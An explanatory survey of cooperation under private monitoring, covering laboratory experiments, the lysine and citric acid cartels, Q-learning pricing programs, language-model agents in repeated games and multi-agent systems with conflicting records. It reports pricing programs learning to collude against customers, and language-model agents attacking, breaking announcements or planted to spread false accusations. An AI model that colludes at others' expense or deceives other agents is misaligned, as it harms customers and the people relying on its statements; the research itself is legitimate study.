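The stakes in these experiments were low. Defecting against a cooperator raised a player's expected earnings by 6 to 8 cents in New York, about 9 yen in Tokyo, and 16 euro cents in both Konstanz experiments. People may be less lenient when a mistake could ruin their business than when it costs them a few cents. Larger stakes would also make cheating more tempting, so cooperation could rise or fall.

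Many games were also too short for disagreements to build up. The expected length of a game in Konstanz was five rounds, and with a 10% error rate, two cooperating players have a 35% chance of playing five rounds without a false signal. The longer games in Tokyo are a better test of whether cooperation can survive repeated errors. A pair there with 90% accurate signals got about six false signals in a game of average length, and people still cooperated 84.5% of the time.

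The players also knew exactly how often signals were wrong. If a partner cooperates 95% of the time and one signal in ten is wrong, a bad signal means there is only a 32% chance that the partner defected. Someone who mistakenly thinks that one signal in a hundred is wrong would put the chance at 84% and have much less reason to be lenient. Outside the laboratory, people usually have to guess the error rate from the same signals they use to judge their partner.

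After each game in New York, Aoyagi and colleagues showed players everything that both partners had done and seen, so that people in all three groups would have the same information to learn from. This also let people with private signals discover that an apparently unprovoked defection had been a response to a false signal, something partners under private monitoring normally never learn.

Aoyagi and colleagues cite an experiment by Feinberg and Snyder (2002), who occasionally altered the payoffs that players saw in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Players cooperated less when the experimenters did not tell them afterwards which payoffs had been altered. Such feedback could make people more lenient in later games.

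## Cartels whose members could not see each other's prices

A cartel is a group of firms that agree to keep prices high or to divide a market. Its members can have millions at stake, while trusting a partner in a laboratory experiment risks a few cents. Members cooperate, at their customers' expense, by keeping to the agreement, and defect by secretly charging less or selling more than agreed.

Firms that sell to other firms often negotiate each price in private, so their cartels are a real case of private monitoring. Prosecutions have left unusually detailed records of these cartels. *How Do Cartels Operate?* (Harrington, 2006) draws on about 20 cases from European Commission decisions, some of which are more than 200 pages long.

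### Cheating or bad luck

The earlier example of firms that cut prices in secret comes from Stigler's *A Theory of Oligopoly* (1964). He argued that a firm has to infer such cuts mainly from the customers it loses to a rival. Customers' own reports of prices are unreliable, because buyers sometimes invent low offers to see whether a seller will match them.

*Introduction to Stigler's Theory of Oligopoly* (2010) compares the problem to a dice game in which a player expects to lose 15 rounds out of 50 but loses 20. If the die is fair and the chance of losing each round is 30%, the player would lose at least 20 rounds out of 50 about 8% of the time, at least 40 out of 100 about 2% of the time, and at least 400 out of 1,000 practically never. A firm can therefore detect steady cheating if it waits long enough, but the cheat profits in the meantime.

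Stigler calculated how much business a price-cutter could gain before its rivals became suspicious. In his model, a firm suspects a rival if the firm loses unusually many customers and that rival picks up an unusually large share of them. He set the thresholds so that both would happen together by chance about 10% of the time. With ten sellers and 100 regular customers, each with a 90% chance of staying with the same seller in each round of buying, a price-cutter could raise its sales by 5.4% at the expense of any one rival, or by about 50% at the expense of all nine, without arousing suspicion. If the nine pooled their information, the most it could gain undetected would fall to about 29%. Stigler added that pooled information is less reliable, because one of the firms supplying it may be the cheat.

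He expected collusion to work best against buyers who reveal what they pay, such as governments that open sealed bids in public. He also thought the best way to prevent secret price cuts was to fix each firm's market share, inspect output and compensate firms that fell short. The lysine cartel later used a similar method.

### The lysine and citric acid cartels

In the early 1990s, five firms from Japan, South Korea and the United States formed a worldwide cartel in lysine, an amino acid that manufacturers add to animal feed. The European Commission's *Commission Decision of 7 June 2000* (2000) puts the 1995 lysine sales of the two largest members, Ajinomoto and Archer Daniels Midland (ADM), at about $239 million and $202 million.

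At first the five firms agreed only on prices. Harrington reports that the price rose to $0.98 a pound after November 1992 but had fallen to $0.68 by March 1993. In late 1993 the firms agreed on sales quotas, after which the cartel was highly effective. *Private Monitoring and Communication in Cartels* (Harrington and Skrzypacz, 2011) lists agreed quotas for 1992, so the firms may have discussed quotas well before they kept to them.

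Each month, the firms phoned or mailed their sales figures to Kanji Mimoto, an Ajinomoto employee. He compiled them into a "scorecard", which the members received and discussed at quarterly meetings. Mimoto later testified that a company that was over its quota at the end of 1994 had to buy lysine from a company that was under its own. The members tried to avoid this by adjusting their sales during the year. When ADM fell behind, the others slowed their sales so that it could catch up.

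The scorecard gave the firms a common record, but nothing guaranteed that its figures were true. Ajinomoto hid 3,500 tons from the cartel's auditors. Cheil, a Korean member, told the Commission that it had always understated its sales, but it had an interest in playing down its part in the cartel. In January 1995, the members were pleased to find that reported sales had nearly matched quotas. Because the members had supplied the figures themselves, the match could reflect compliance, hidden sales or both.

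The citric acid cartel, which ran from 1991 to 1995, worked much the same way. Members sent monthly figures to the Swiss company Hoffmann-La Roche, which read the results back to them by telephone. Swiss accountants also audited the figures each year. The audits made lying harder, but firms could hide sales from auditors too, as in the lysine case.

In November 1991, the German company Haarmann & Reimer was so far above its quota that it was obliged to buy 7,000 tons from ADM. It was reluctant to pay, but gave in after a Roche executive warned that refusing would destroy the trust the cartel depended on. The companies still had a dispute despite the shared figures, but it was about payment rather than who had sold too much.

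From mid-1993, growing imports from China made it harder to keep prices up, and members increasingly accused each other of cheating. One would expect this from Stigler's account, since a firm that loses customers to an outsider may blame another member.

Outside data occasionally show how honestly cartel members reported their sales. In the cartel for sorbates, a group of food preservatives, official statistics showed that the Japanese members were exporting more than they reported. In the carbonless paper cartel, the European Commission compared the sales figures members exchanged with their actual sales and found them accurate.

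### Why a firm might report its own sales honestly

Harrington and Skrzypacz wanted to explain how cartels like these could work when members usually could not verify each other's reports. In the folk theorems with communication described earlier, a player's fine depends on what others report about it. Here each firm reports on itself and pays more if it reports higher sales, so it has an obvious reason to understate them. In their model, each period has five steps:

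1. Each firm secretly sets its price.
2. It learns its own sales, but not the others' sales or total demand.
3. All firms announce their sales at the same time.
4. Each firm pays a fixed amount for every unit it reported, and the other firms share the money equally.
5. A public random draw decides whether the cartel continues. The lower the total of the reports, the greater the chance that the cartel ends and the firms go back to competing.

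Suppose there are three firms, A, B and C, and the payment is $100 a ton. Total demand is equally likely to be any amount from 240 to 360 tons a month, whatever the firms charge. One month, A sells 120 tons and B and C sell 90 each, and all three report honestly.

| Firm | Reported sales | Pays | Receives | Net transfer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 120 tons | $12,000 | $9,000 | −$3,000 |
| B | 90 tons | $9,000 | $10,500 | +$1,500 |
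| C | 90 tons | $9,000 | $10,500 | +$1,500 |

A firm that sold exactly a third of the total would break even. Firm A sold 20 tons more than that and pays $150 for each extra ton, much as a lysine producer above its quota had to buy from a producer below its quota.

These payments discourage price cuts. For every ton that A takes from a rival, it pays $100 more and receives $50 less. If the competitive price is cost plus a fixed margin, the firms can charge $150 a ton above it without making undercutting any more tempting.

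A could save $1,000 by reporting 110 tons instead of 120, but this would lower the reported total and make the cartel more likely to end. At a monthly discount factor of 0.99, belonging to the cartel is worth about $900,000 more to A than competing. If each missing ton raises the chance of collapse by about 0.011 percentage points, hiding ten tons costs A about $1,000 in expected future profit, which cancels the saving. If the increase per ton is slightly larger, A does better by telling the truth. The chance of collapse also rises if the reports total more than 360 tons, the most that customers ever buy, so that firms are deterred from exaggerating their sales.

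Honest reports can also end the cartel, because nobody can tell low demand from lying. In the example, this has about a 0.7% chance of happening in an average month. The risk reduces each firm's average gain from the cartel from $15,000 a month to $9,000, and the firms would not recover the difference by being more patient.

If low demand is too common, the cartel is likely to end so soon that membership is not worth an honest report. For *n* firms with this kind of competitive price, Harrington and Skrzypacz show that honest reporting is an equilibrium among sufficiently patient firms if

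μ / (M − μ) > n − 1,

where μ is average demand and M is the highest possible demand. In the example, the left side is 300/60 = 5 and the right side is 2. When all levels of demand are equally likely, the highest must be less than n/(n − 2) times the lowest. That means less than three times for three firms, and less than about 1.67 times for five, the number in the lysine cartel.

Harrington and Skrzypacz consider this realistic, because demand for such products rarely changes much without warning. The European Commission's decision gives some reason for doubt, since it describes how feed manufacturers quickly change their recipes when ingredient prices move, which can cause swings in lysine use. But soybean prices are public, so the firms could have anticipated part of these swings. The assumption that total demand does not depend on the cartel's price may be a bigger problem, because buyers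 could replace lysine with soybean. Harrington and Skrzypacz expect honest reporting to remain an equilibrium without this assumption, but they have not proved it.

In the model, payments deal with ordinary differences in sales, so the firms don't need a price war each time one of them sells too much, but they still need the threat of one to make them report their sales honestly. That threat is the least documented part of the model's account of cartels. Harrington and Skrzypacz found little evidence that cartel members discussed what would end their agreement. Even the International Steel Agreement of 1926, which set a fine of $4 for each ton above quota, did not specify what would happen if a country refused to pay.

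When the Korean lysine producer Sewon demanded a larger quota, ADM threatened to cut the US price to $1.30 a kilogram, well below Sewon's target of $2.20. The threat was part of a dispute over how to divide the market, not a response to suspiciously low reports.

### Why members might prefer to know less

Some cartels deliberately limited what their members could see. At meetings on the Italian market for isostatic graphite, an industrial material, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales, so everyone saw only the total. The cartel for copper plumbing tubes at first shared a spreadsheet of each member's figures, but from 1998 it used statistics that gave only totals.

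Sugaya and Wolitzky (2018), in *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels*, offer an explanation. Information about other members helps a firm detect cheating, but it also helps the firm decide when and where to cheat. They study cartels in which each firm has a home market and agrees to stay out of the others' markets. More information makes such an agreement harder to sustain if three main conditions hold:

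- A firm always notices when another member enters its home market.
- It can set the best price at home without knowing about conditions elsewhere.
- Members know each other's costs, so they can punish an intruder as harshly as possible.

Under these conditions, a firm has no use for details about foreign markets unless it plans to enter them. Suppose demand in each market is strong half the time and weak the other half, and has an 80% chance of staying the same from one month to the next. With the costs and demand levels from one of Sugaya and Wolitzky's examples, the home firm charges 1.90 after a strong month and 1.60 after a weak one. An intruder's cost is 1 per unit.

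An intruder who does not know last month's demand does best by charging just under 1.60, for an expected profit of 1.14 per market. An intruder who knows it can charge just under 1.90 where demand was strong, which raises the average profit to about 1.34. With ten firms, this knowledge raises the discount factor needed to prevent intrusion from about 0.79 to 0.81, so privacy helps only a little in this case.

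The usual view that more information helps a cartel holds when all signals are public, everyone knows the current state of the market, and firms respond only to what they all know. Better signals then cannot reduce the highest profit the cartel can sustain, because the firms could always agree to ignore the extra detail. But when information is private, nobody can make a firm ignore what it knows. If firms sometimes fail to notice an intruder, more information both helps and hurts the cartel, which may do best with an intermediate amount.

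A cartel with sales quotas and compensation has another reason to share individual figures, because it needs them to work out who owes what to whom.

The evidence for Sugaya and Wolitzky's explanation is thin. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on pooled figures also divided the market by territory or customer, compared with ten of the 20 others. Sugaya and Wolitzky acknowledge that such differences are not statistically significant. They count among the ten the lysine cartel, whose members saw each other's reported sales every quarter. They also mention a simpler possibility, that firms are more willing to reveal their sales if rivals see only the total.

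### What the case files leave out

Harrington warns that the cartels authorities discover may be the less effective ones, and that his account relies mainly on the prosecution's side. Stigler similarly noted that conspiracies without secret price-cutting are less likely to come to light. The files show that firms can collude for years without seeing each other's prices, but they don't show how often such collusion fails.

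The files also contain far more about what firms told each other than about what each had noticed on its own. Experimenters know every signal a player received, so they can calculate how often people cooperate after a bad one. The same calculation for the lysine cartel would require knowing when each firm lost a customer or heard of a discount, and how it interpreted the news.

Sales figures alone can be misleading about whether firms are colluding. *Cartel Sales Dynamics when Monitoring for Compliance is More Frequent than Punishment* (Harrington and Montero, 2014) discusses three Chilean chicken producers that prosecutors accused of agreeing on weekly quotas. Their weekly sales were often 10% or 20% above or below the alleged quotas, but the annual differences were much smaller. The firms may have had annual quotas and made up for each week's difference later. But random weekly differences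 would also largely cancel out over a year if the firms were competing.

Finally, prosecutors look for firms that communicate. Firms that keep prices high without exchanging reports, whether managers or pricing algorithms set the prices, leave no scorecard as evidence. The lysine and citric acid cases therefore cannot show whether collusion under private monitoring requires communication.

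## Artificial agents in repeated games

Simulations can test directly whether collusion requires communication, because the researcher decides what each program observes and whether it can send messages. Economists have run many simulations with pricing programs, and other researchers have recently had language models play repeated games. In these studies, however, "noise" often means something other than conflicting signals, and a "private history" may contain no signals. Few experiments give two agents different signals of the same behaviour.

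### Pricing programs that see the same price

Many simulations use Q-learning, in which a program learns by trial and error. The program keeps a table of the estimated long-run payoff from each action in each situation. It usually takes the action with the highest estimate but sometimes tries another at random. After seeing the result, it adjusts the estimate for the action it took.

In *Algorithmic Collusion with Imperfect Monitoring*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) had two Q-learning programs choose how much to produce each period. Neither program saw the other's output, but both saw the market price. The price was 310 minus total output when demand was high and 290 minus total output when it was low, and each level of demand was equally likely. If both programs produce 80, for example, the price is 150 or 130. A program that produced 80 and sees a price of 130 can't determine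 from the price whether demand was low and its rival also produced 80, or demand was high and its rival produced 100.

Competing firms would produce 100 each, and perfectly colluding firms would produce 75. Averaged over 1,000 runs, the programs' profits ended up 76% of the way from the competitive level to the fully collusive one. This rose to 84% when demand was constant and the programs could see each other's output, and was still 72% when demand varied more widely, from 250 to 350.

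The programs remembered only the last price, and the lower it was, the more they produced. After a deviation or a fall in demand, both increased their output, which kept the price low. But each response was slightly weaker than the last, so output gradually returned to the collusive level. This weakening ended the punishment even though a program that remembers only one period can't count how long a punishment has lasted.

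Both programs reacted to the same price, so they started and ended their price wars together. This is public monitoring, so the result does not show what would happen if one program saw a low price while the other saw a normal one.

It is also unclear how much these simulations reveal about real markets. A run ended only when neither program's strategy had changed for 100,000 periods in a row. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also notes that there is no evidence that firms widely use Q-learning to set prices.

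### Learners that get different signals

*Learned Collusion* (Compte, 2023) makes the comparison that is missing from the market simulation. Two Q-learning programs play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each program sees only its own payoff, which in each round is either 5 or 0, minus 2.5 if it cooperated. The chance of receiving the 5 is 90% if both cooperate, 50% if only one does and 20% if neither does. On average, mutual cooperation therefore gives each program 2 and mutual defection gives each 1, while a lone defector gets 2.5 and a lone cooperator gets 0.

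In one version, a single random draw determines whether both programs receive the 5 or neither does, which amounts to a public signal. In the other, each program has its own draw, so the signals are private and conditionally independent. Each program's payoffs are equally noisy in both versions, which differ only in whether the programs share that noise.

| How often each program experiments | Both cooperate, shared luck | Both cooperate, separate luck | Both defect, shared luck | Both defect, separate luck |
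|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of rounds | 48% | 5% | 39% | 82% |
| 10% | 23% | 8% | 57% | 73% |
| 15% | 15% | 9% | 61% | 67% |
| 20% | 8% | 7% | 64% | 65% |

Cooperation almost disappeared when the programs rarely experimented and chance affected each one separately. At higher rates of experimentation, cooperation was rare even without separate luck, because random defections kept interrupting it.

The difference between the two versions came from spells of defection, which lasted much longer when luck was separate. Spells of cooperation lasted about as long in both. To leave mutual defection, both programs have to switch at about the same time, since cooperating alone gives a low payoff. A run of bad outcomes lowers both programs' estimates for defection at the same time if they share their luck, but usually lowers only one program's estimate if they don't. With 10% experimentation, it took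 a median of 17 rounds for one program to rate cooperation higher than defection when luck was separate, compared with 23 when it was shared. But with separate luck, the other program was most likely still defecting at that point. The programs had no rule for punishment, yet returning to cooperation together was the same problem for them as for players who punish after private signals.

Compte then let each program's owner add a fixed bonus to the estimated value of cooperating. With separate luck and 10% experimentation, two programs without a bonus earned an average of 1.12. When both owners added 0.06, the average rose to 1.78, about the same as with shared luck. Neither owner could do better by switching to another of the seven available bonuses, which ranged from 0 to 0.12. Like generous tit-for-tat, a program with a bonus keeps cooperating after some bad outcomes.

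This remedy has two weaknesses. The owners could choose only the size of the bonus, so the simulations don't show whether an owner would gain by switching to an entirely different program. And if one owner adds no bonus, the other can raise its own payoff only from 1.12 to 1.15 by adding one. Owners who adjust their programs separately might therefore never reach the better outcome.

### What learning theory covers

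The programs in Compte's simulations had no memory of earlier rounds beyond their payoff estimates, so they could not learn a strategy such as tit-for-tat. *The Bounds of Algorithmic Collusion* (Askenazi-Golan, Mergoni Cecchelli and colleagues, 2024) studies programs that remember a fixed number of recent rounds. It proves that under perfect monitoring, Q-learning programs can settle on almost any payoffs that the folk theorem allows if they start close enough to a suitable strict equilibrium. The result extends to public signals if the equilibrium is strict and can be played with limited memory.

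Private signals are harder because, in the usual kind of equilibrium, players keep updating their beliefs about each other's histories and never discard what they have learned. A program with a fixed memory generally can't do this. Askenazi-Golan and colleagues can show only that programs may settle on strategies that are each strictly better than any other strategy with the same memory. Some of these are not equilibria in the usual sense, because a player with a longer memory could do better. The result also doesn't cover belief-free equilibria, because they require players to be exactly indifferent. It therefore remains open whether programs with private signals would learn to cooperate.

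*How Learning Selects Equilibria and When It Leads to Collusion* (Wang and Wu, 2026) studies firms that learn from public signals. The firms form beliefs about their rivals' strategies, test them against what they observe, and discard those that fail. They sometimes discard beliefs that pass, too, and do so more often when their profits are low, so an outcome that leaves one firm badly off is likely to break down. Wang and Wu prove that, with suitably tuned learning, the firms collude nearly all the time if they are patient enough, remember enough and get accurate enough signals. In this result, however, the firms all base their output on the same recent public signals, so they never disagree about what happened.

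### Language models with private histories or a public log

A language model can read the rules of a game and state its choice in words, so researchers can use it as a player without training it for that game. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (Chupilkin, 2026), pairs of agents chose in each period whether to attack or do nothing. The best outcome for an agent was attacking alone, followed by mutual restraint, mutual attack, and being attacked while doing nothing. The game ended after any attack or after ten periods, but the agents did not know how long it could last.

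In the baseline condition, each agent could see a private history of its own past choices and the reasons it had given for them. This history held no signals about the other agent. The agents didn't need any, because an attack would have ended the game, so neither could mistake the other's restraint for an attack. In the communication condition, the agents could also write messages in a public log that both could read in later periods.

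Four models played 20 games each in both conditions.

| | Private history only | Private history and public log |
|---|---|---|
| Games played | 80 | 80 |
| Games that ended in an attack | 52 (65%) | 34 (42.5%) |
| Attacks in the first period | 51 | 33 |
| Games in which only one agent attacked | 25 | 27 |

The log reduced the attack rate by 45 percentage points for GPT-5 Mini, 40 for Gemini and 5 for GPT-5. Claude Sonnet never attacked in either condition.

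The messages themselves are unlikely to explain why agents with a log started out more cooperative, because almost all the attacks came in the first period, when the log was still empty. The agents must have been reacting to the prospect of exchanging messages, or to the different wording of their instructions. Games that got past the first period nearly always stayed peaceful, with one later attack in 29 games without a log and one in 47 games with a log. People who chat before a game also start out more cooperative, but in the laboratory experiments they had read each other's messages before they made their first choice.

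### Gossip about acts that only one agent saw

*Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (Zhu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can report events others did not see. The agents play the donation game from the population models, in which a donor can give up c to provide the recipient with a larger benefit b. They alternate between the two roles, and no pair meets twice. Only the recipient sees what the donor does, and it sees this correctly, so monitoring is private but no two agents get conflicting signals.

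Zhu and colleagues argue that without gossip, the only equilibrium is for everyone to refuse to help:

1. Nobody except the recipient knows what the donor did.
2. The recipient never meets the donor again, so it cannot reward or punish the donor.
3. The donor's future payoff V is therefore the same whatever it does. Helping gives −c + γV and refusing gives γV, where γ is the discount factor.
4. Refusing is better by c in every round and after every history.

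The third step also requires that the recipient's reaction never reaches the donor through other agents. In a small group it might, because refusals can spread from one agent to the next, as in the earlier games with changing partners. In a very large population, the refusals would practically never reach the donor, so the step holds. An endless game without repeated pairings would need an unlimited population anyway.

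Gossip makes another equilibrium possible. Suppose each recipient announces truthfully what the donor did, and donors help only those whom nobody has reported for refusing. A donor who always helps then alternates between paying c and receiving b, which is worth

−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets nothing from then on, so helping is worthwhile if γ is at least c/b. As in the earlier three-player example with fines, the recipient has no strict reason to be honest. Universal refusal also remains an equilibrium.

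To test this, Zhu and colleagues instructed eight language models to maximise their own long-run payoff in a game without a fixed end. In the gossip condition, each recipient wrote a public message about the donor in one of five tones, from praise to harsh criticism. Each model played five runs per condition, and every agent was the donor four times in each run.

| Model | Cooperation without gossip | Cooperation with gossip |
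|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1, reasoning mode | 0% | 100% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 36% | 99% |
| o4-mini | 0% | 98% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1, chat mode | 0% | 94% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0% | 94% |
| Kimi-K2 | 0% | 73% |
| Qwen3-235B | 0% | 69% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8% | 60% |

The increase is large for every model, though the last three rates are imprecise, with standard errors of 16 to 24 percentage points. The instructions may have contributed to the effect. Donors in the games without gossip were told that nobody else would observe their action, while donors in the games with gossip were told that all future agents would see a permanent message about it.

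The agents also coped with some deliberate lies. Zhu and colleagues added two agents who never helped, praised each other and falsely criticised everyone else. With most models, the regular agents still earned more than these two, partly because they compared the public messages with their own experience. Misperception is a different problem, because an honest recipient with a false signal would spread a false accusation without knowing it.

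Agents must also agree on what messages mean. When Zhu and colleagues replaced the written gossip with a 1 or a 0, cooperation dropped sharply unless they told the agents in the instructions which number was good.

In *When Agents Lie*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found a similar problem with ordinary language. Groups of five agents announced what they would do, then acted, and afterwards saw every announcement, action and payoff. In groups that mixed GPT-5.2, Llama 4 Maverick and Claude Opus 4.6, some models treated announcements as commitments and others as cheap talk. The resulting differences in payoffs appeared in the first round and lasted through all ten.

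An agent that broke its announcement was not always exploiting the others. In a game where five diners split the bill, Llama agents broke their announcements 98% of the time, mostly by announcing an expensive meal and then ordering a cheap one, which benefited the whole group.

### How much history agents remember

In theory, a short memory can help players cooperate when their signals almost agree, because any disagreement about the past soon drops out of memory. *The Memory Curse* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that a short memory can also help language models that see exactly the same history. Seven open models played four games for up to 500 rounds, with a 99% chance of continuing after each round. All the agents in a game could see everyone's past choices without error, but only for a fixed number of recent rounds, from 0 to 80. Cooperation fell as the number of visible rounds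 grew in 18 of the 28 combinations of model and game.

The table compares two-round and 80-round histories in the prisoner's dilemma and in a three-player game where agents can contribute to a shared pool.

| Model | Prisoner's dilemma, 2 rounds | Prisoner's dilemma, 80 rounds | Shared pool, 2 rounds | Shared pool, 80 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100% | 100% | 99% | 98% |
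| Gemma-3-12B | 100% | 100% | 74% | 53% |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100% | 100% | 83% | 46% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100% | 100% | 75% | 4% |
| Mistral-7B | 97% | 85% | 75% | 50% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92% | 21% | 44% | 5% |

So the effect is not universal. In the prisoner's dilemma, five of the seven models cooperated all the time with either history length.

The decline seems to come from the content of the history rather than its length. In a game about trusting a partner, Liu and colleagues kept the history at 80 rounds but replaced all except the latest two with invented records of mutual cooperation. This restored much of the lost cooperation in all five models they tested. Asking the agents to reason explicitly often reduced cooperation, because they spent part of their reasoning listing past defections. In one game with an 80-round history, Llama-3.3-70B cooperated 100% of the time when it gave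 only its decision and 7% of the time when it reasoned first.

Liu and colleagues also retrained Mistral-7B on examples of reasoning about long-term benefits. With an 80-round history, its cooperation rose to 100% in the prisoner's dilemma and nearly 100% in the shared-pool game. The researchers had selected the examples for their style of reasoning, but 98% of the examples ended in cooperation. The model may therefore have learned simply to cooperate, which would leave it open to exploitation.

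One of their tests comes closer to private monitoring. It paired agents that could see two rounds with agents that could see 80, so both had correct records but one record was shorter. The agents with the longer history cooperated less, by 28 percentage points for Llama-4-Scout in the trust game. An agent with a long history can react to a defection that its partner can no longer see, leaving the partner unable to explain the reaction.

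False signals could make a long history more damaging. If one signal in ten is wrong, a record of 80 rounds of unbroken cooperation will contain eight false defections on average, while a two-round record has only a 19% chance of containing any. But an agent could also use a long record to estimate how often its signals are wrong, and then discount the false ones. Liu and colleagues' results don't show which effect would be stronger, because every defection in their histories really happened.

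### Missing tests with conflicting signals

A single search of the preprint archive arXiv found no experiment in which each language model got its own noisy signal of its partner's action, but it may have missed some.

Without such an experiment, the high cooperation rates of some models are weak evidence of how they would behave under private monitoring. The five models that always cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma never saw a defection there, whether real or falsely signaled. They might dismiss a false signal as an error, as a player who is certain of its partner's strategy should, or they might retaliate and start a feud. It is also unknown whether language models would punish more as signals became noisier, as belief-free equilibria require, or slightly less, as the students in Tokyo did.

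The experiments also do not show whether a public log or gossip can repair a misunderstanding. Chupilkin's agents received no false signals, and the recipients in the donation game reported acts they had seen correctly. A direct test would let agents misperceive each other's moves at a known rate, and compare pairs that see the same signals with pairs that see different ones, with and without messages. Compte's simulations include the first comparison, but his programs only average their past payoffs, so they cannot consider what a partner might have seen or ask the partner about it.

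## Agents with separate contexts and logs

Outside games, language-model agents already end up with different records of the same event. Companies use teams of agents to review documents, write software and run computer systems. Each agent usually works from its own context window, the text a model can take into account at one time, and sees only part of what the others see. The engineers who build these teams treat conflicting records as a problem of lost or outdated information. In 2026, several groups measured this problem and tested ways to reduce it.

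### One delivery, two accounts

Suppose agent A works for a supplier and agent B for a buyer. A carrier leaves pallet 17 at the buyer's warehouse at 11:40, and A logs it as sent. At noon, B logs it as not received and holds back the payment. B could have made this mistake in at least five ways.

| Cause | What happened |
|---|---|
| Separate contexts | The carrier's receipt went to A, and nobody passed it on to B |
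| Lossy summary | A third agent read all of the day's warehouse entries and sent B a summary that left out pallet 17 |
| Stale read | B read the stock list at 11:30 and did not look again |
| Overwritten state | The warehouse added the pallet to the stock list, but another agent then saved an older copy over it |
| Missed message | The warehouse sent B a notice, which failed to arrive |

A's log now shows a delivery followed by an unexplained refusal to pay, while B's shows a missing pallet. According to each log, the other side defected first, as with the two tit-for-tat players after a false signal.

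Stale reads are an easy mistake for a language model to make. *CoAgent* (Lyu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a value an agent has read stays unchanged in its context. The agent keeps relying on that value until it reads it again or learns that it has changed.

An agent can receive correct information and later lose it through a lossy summary or an overwritten list. Players in the standard theory never lose a signal this way. In *Always-On Agents*, a survey of agents with lasting memory, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) warn that condensing old records can delete the exact identifier or date that a later action needs. Old memories can also override fresh observations if nothing marks the memories as out of date.

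Another difference is that players in the running example know that one signal in ten is wrong. *Belief Memory* (2026) points out that agents' memory systems usually store conclusions from noisy observations as settled facts. "Never received" looks the same in B's log whether B searched the warehouse or glanced at an old list. If B had written "not on the stock list at 11:30", its record would be true and would not contradict A's.

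### Evidence lost between agents

*Multi-Agent Memory Inconsistency* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) traces where such information disappears. In its 11 tasks, agents search a collection of legal and business documents for problems and write a report. The researchers planted 73 conflicts, each by changing a number, such as a company's revenue, in some documents but not in others. A good report would point out that the figures disagree.

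Three models, GPT-5.6 Luna, GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, did every task twice under each of three arrangements, with similar budgets. In the first, a single agent did everything. In the second, a lead agent could read documents itself or hand them to workers with their own contexts. In the third, only the workers could read the documents, so the lead had to rely on their reports. Each arrangement gave 438 chances to spot a conflict.

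| | One agent | Lead may use workers | Lead must use workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents between them read both figures | 50.2% | 62.8% | 68.7% |
| The lead had both figures | 50.2% | 54.8% | 24.4% |
| The report flagged the conflict | 16.2% | 24.2% | 13.2% |

Teams that had to use workers found the most conflicting pairs but flagged the fewest. Between them, their workers read both figures in 301 cases but passed both on in only 106. They left out one or both figures in 73.2% of cases where different workers had read them, compared with 50.5% where one worker had read both. A worker who sees only one figure has no reason to think it matters. But workers who had seen both still left out at least one figure about half the time, so splitting the documents explains only some of the omissions.

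Leads also failed to flag many of the conflicts that did reach them. They flagged 72.2% of conflicts when one worker had supplied both figures, but 17.1% when the figures came from different workers. A single agent flagged 33.3% of the first set and 28.6% of the second, which suggests the second set was not much harder in itself.

The gap between 72.2% and 17.1% may overstate the effect of splitting the evidence. The gap comes from about 72 conflicts of the first kind and 35 of the second, and Zhang and colleagues did not assign them at random. A worker who reports both figures may also have noticed the conflict and told the lead about it, leaving the lead less to work out.

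Zhang and colleagues recommend letting workers' reading overlap and letting leads check documents themselves, since teams did best when the lead could choose whether to use workers. The clearest support comes from Claude Haiku 5.5, which used workers in every such run and flagged 30.1% of conflicts, compared with 15.8% when working alone. The two GPT models also improved when given the choice, but their workers hardly ever supplied both figures in a conflict, so teamwork probably does not explain the improvement.

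Similar problems occur in everyday use. *Understanding Issues, Causes and Solutions in Open-Source LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (Rehman, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) covers 22,848 closed problem reports and requests from 21 software projects, of which 944 concerned multi-agent systems. Of these 944, 42 involved context loss, in which shared information fails to carry over from one agent to the next, and 36 involved state inconsistency, in which agents see different versions of the same information. In one project, the second agent in a sequence often could not see what the first had stored.

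Together, these make up about 8% of the 944 reports. This figure doesn't give a failure rate, because nobody counted the successful runs, and it leaves out cases where two agents' records differed and no one noticed.

### Acting on outdated information

Lyu and colleagues recorded a stale read on a live cluster, a group of machines that together run many services. Agent A had to repair every service running a faulty version of its software. Agent B had to make a test copy of one service, using whatever version it was running.

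A listed the faulty services before the copy existed. B then read the faulty version and made its copy, and A repaired the original about two seconds later. Both agents reported success, but the copy still had the fault. If either agent had finished before the other started, the copy would have ended up correct. Lyu and colleagues argue that a stronger model would have done the same, because every step was reasonable given what the agent had seen.

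Databases usually prevent this either by locking any item that a program is using, so that others have to wait, or by letting programs run freely and making one start again if they conflict. Both methods waste a lot of time when the programs are language-model agents, which read widely and can take minutes over a task. Lyu and colleagues built CoAgent, which instead notifies an agent when something it has read changes. The agent then decides whether the change matters and repairs only the affected work.

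| Method | Time in the example above | Result | Average speed on ten pairs of tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent after the other | 50.2 seconds | correct | 1.0 |
| No coordination | 31.8 seconds | wrong | about 1.5 |
| Locks | 53.1 seconds | correct | 1.04 |
| Start again after a conflict | 63.7 seconds | correct | 0.93 |
| CoAgent | 32.8 seconds | correct | 1.4 |

Without coordination, 13% of trials on the ten pairs of tasks ended correctly. Lyu and colleagues designed the pairs to conflict, so uncoordinated agents would presumably do better on ordinary work. CoAgent's success rate came within about 5% of the rate for running the agents one after the other, and it processed about 15% more text. In five of 100 trials, an agent received a notice but misjudged whether it mattered.

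Notices alone can leave agents correcting their work endlessly. Suppose one agent must set x to half of y, while another must set y to half of x. If each is notified of the other's changes, every correction prompts another. This resembles a feud between tit-for-tat players, although these agents are trying to help. CoAgent prevents the loop by putting the agents in a fixed order at the start and notifying each one only of changes by agents earlier in the order.

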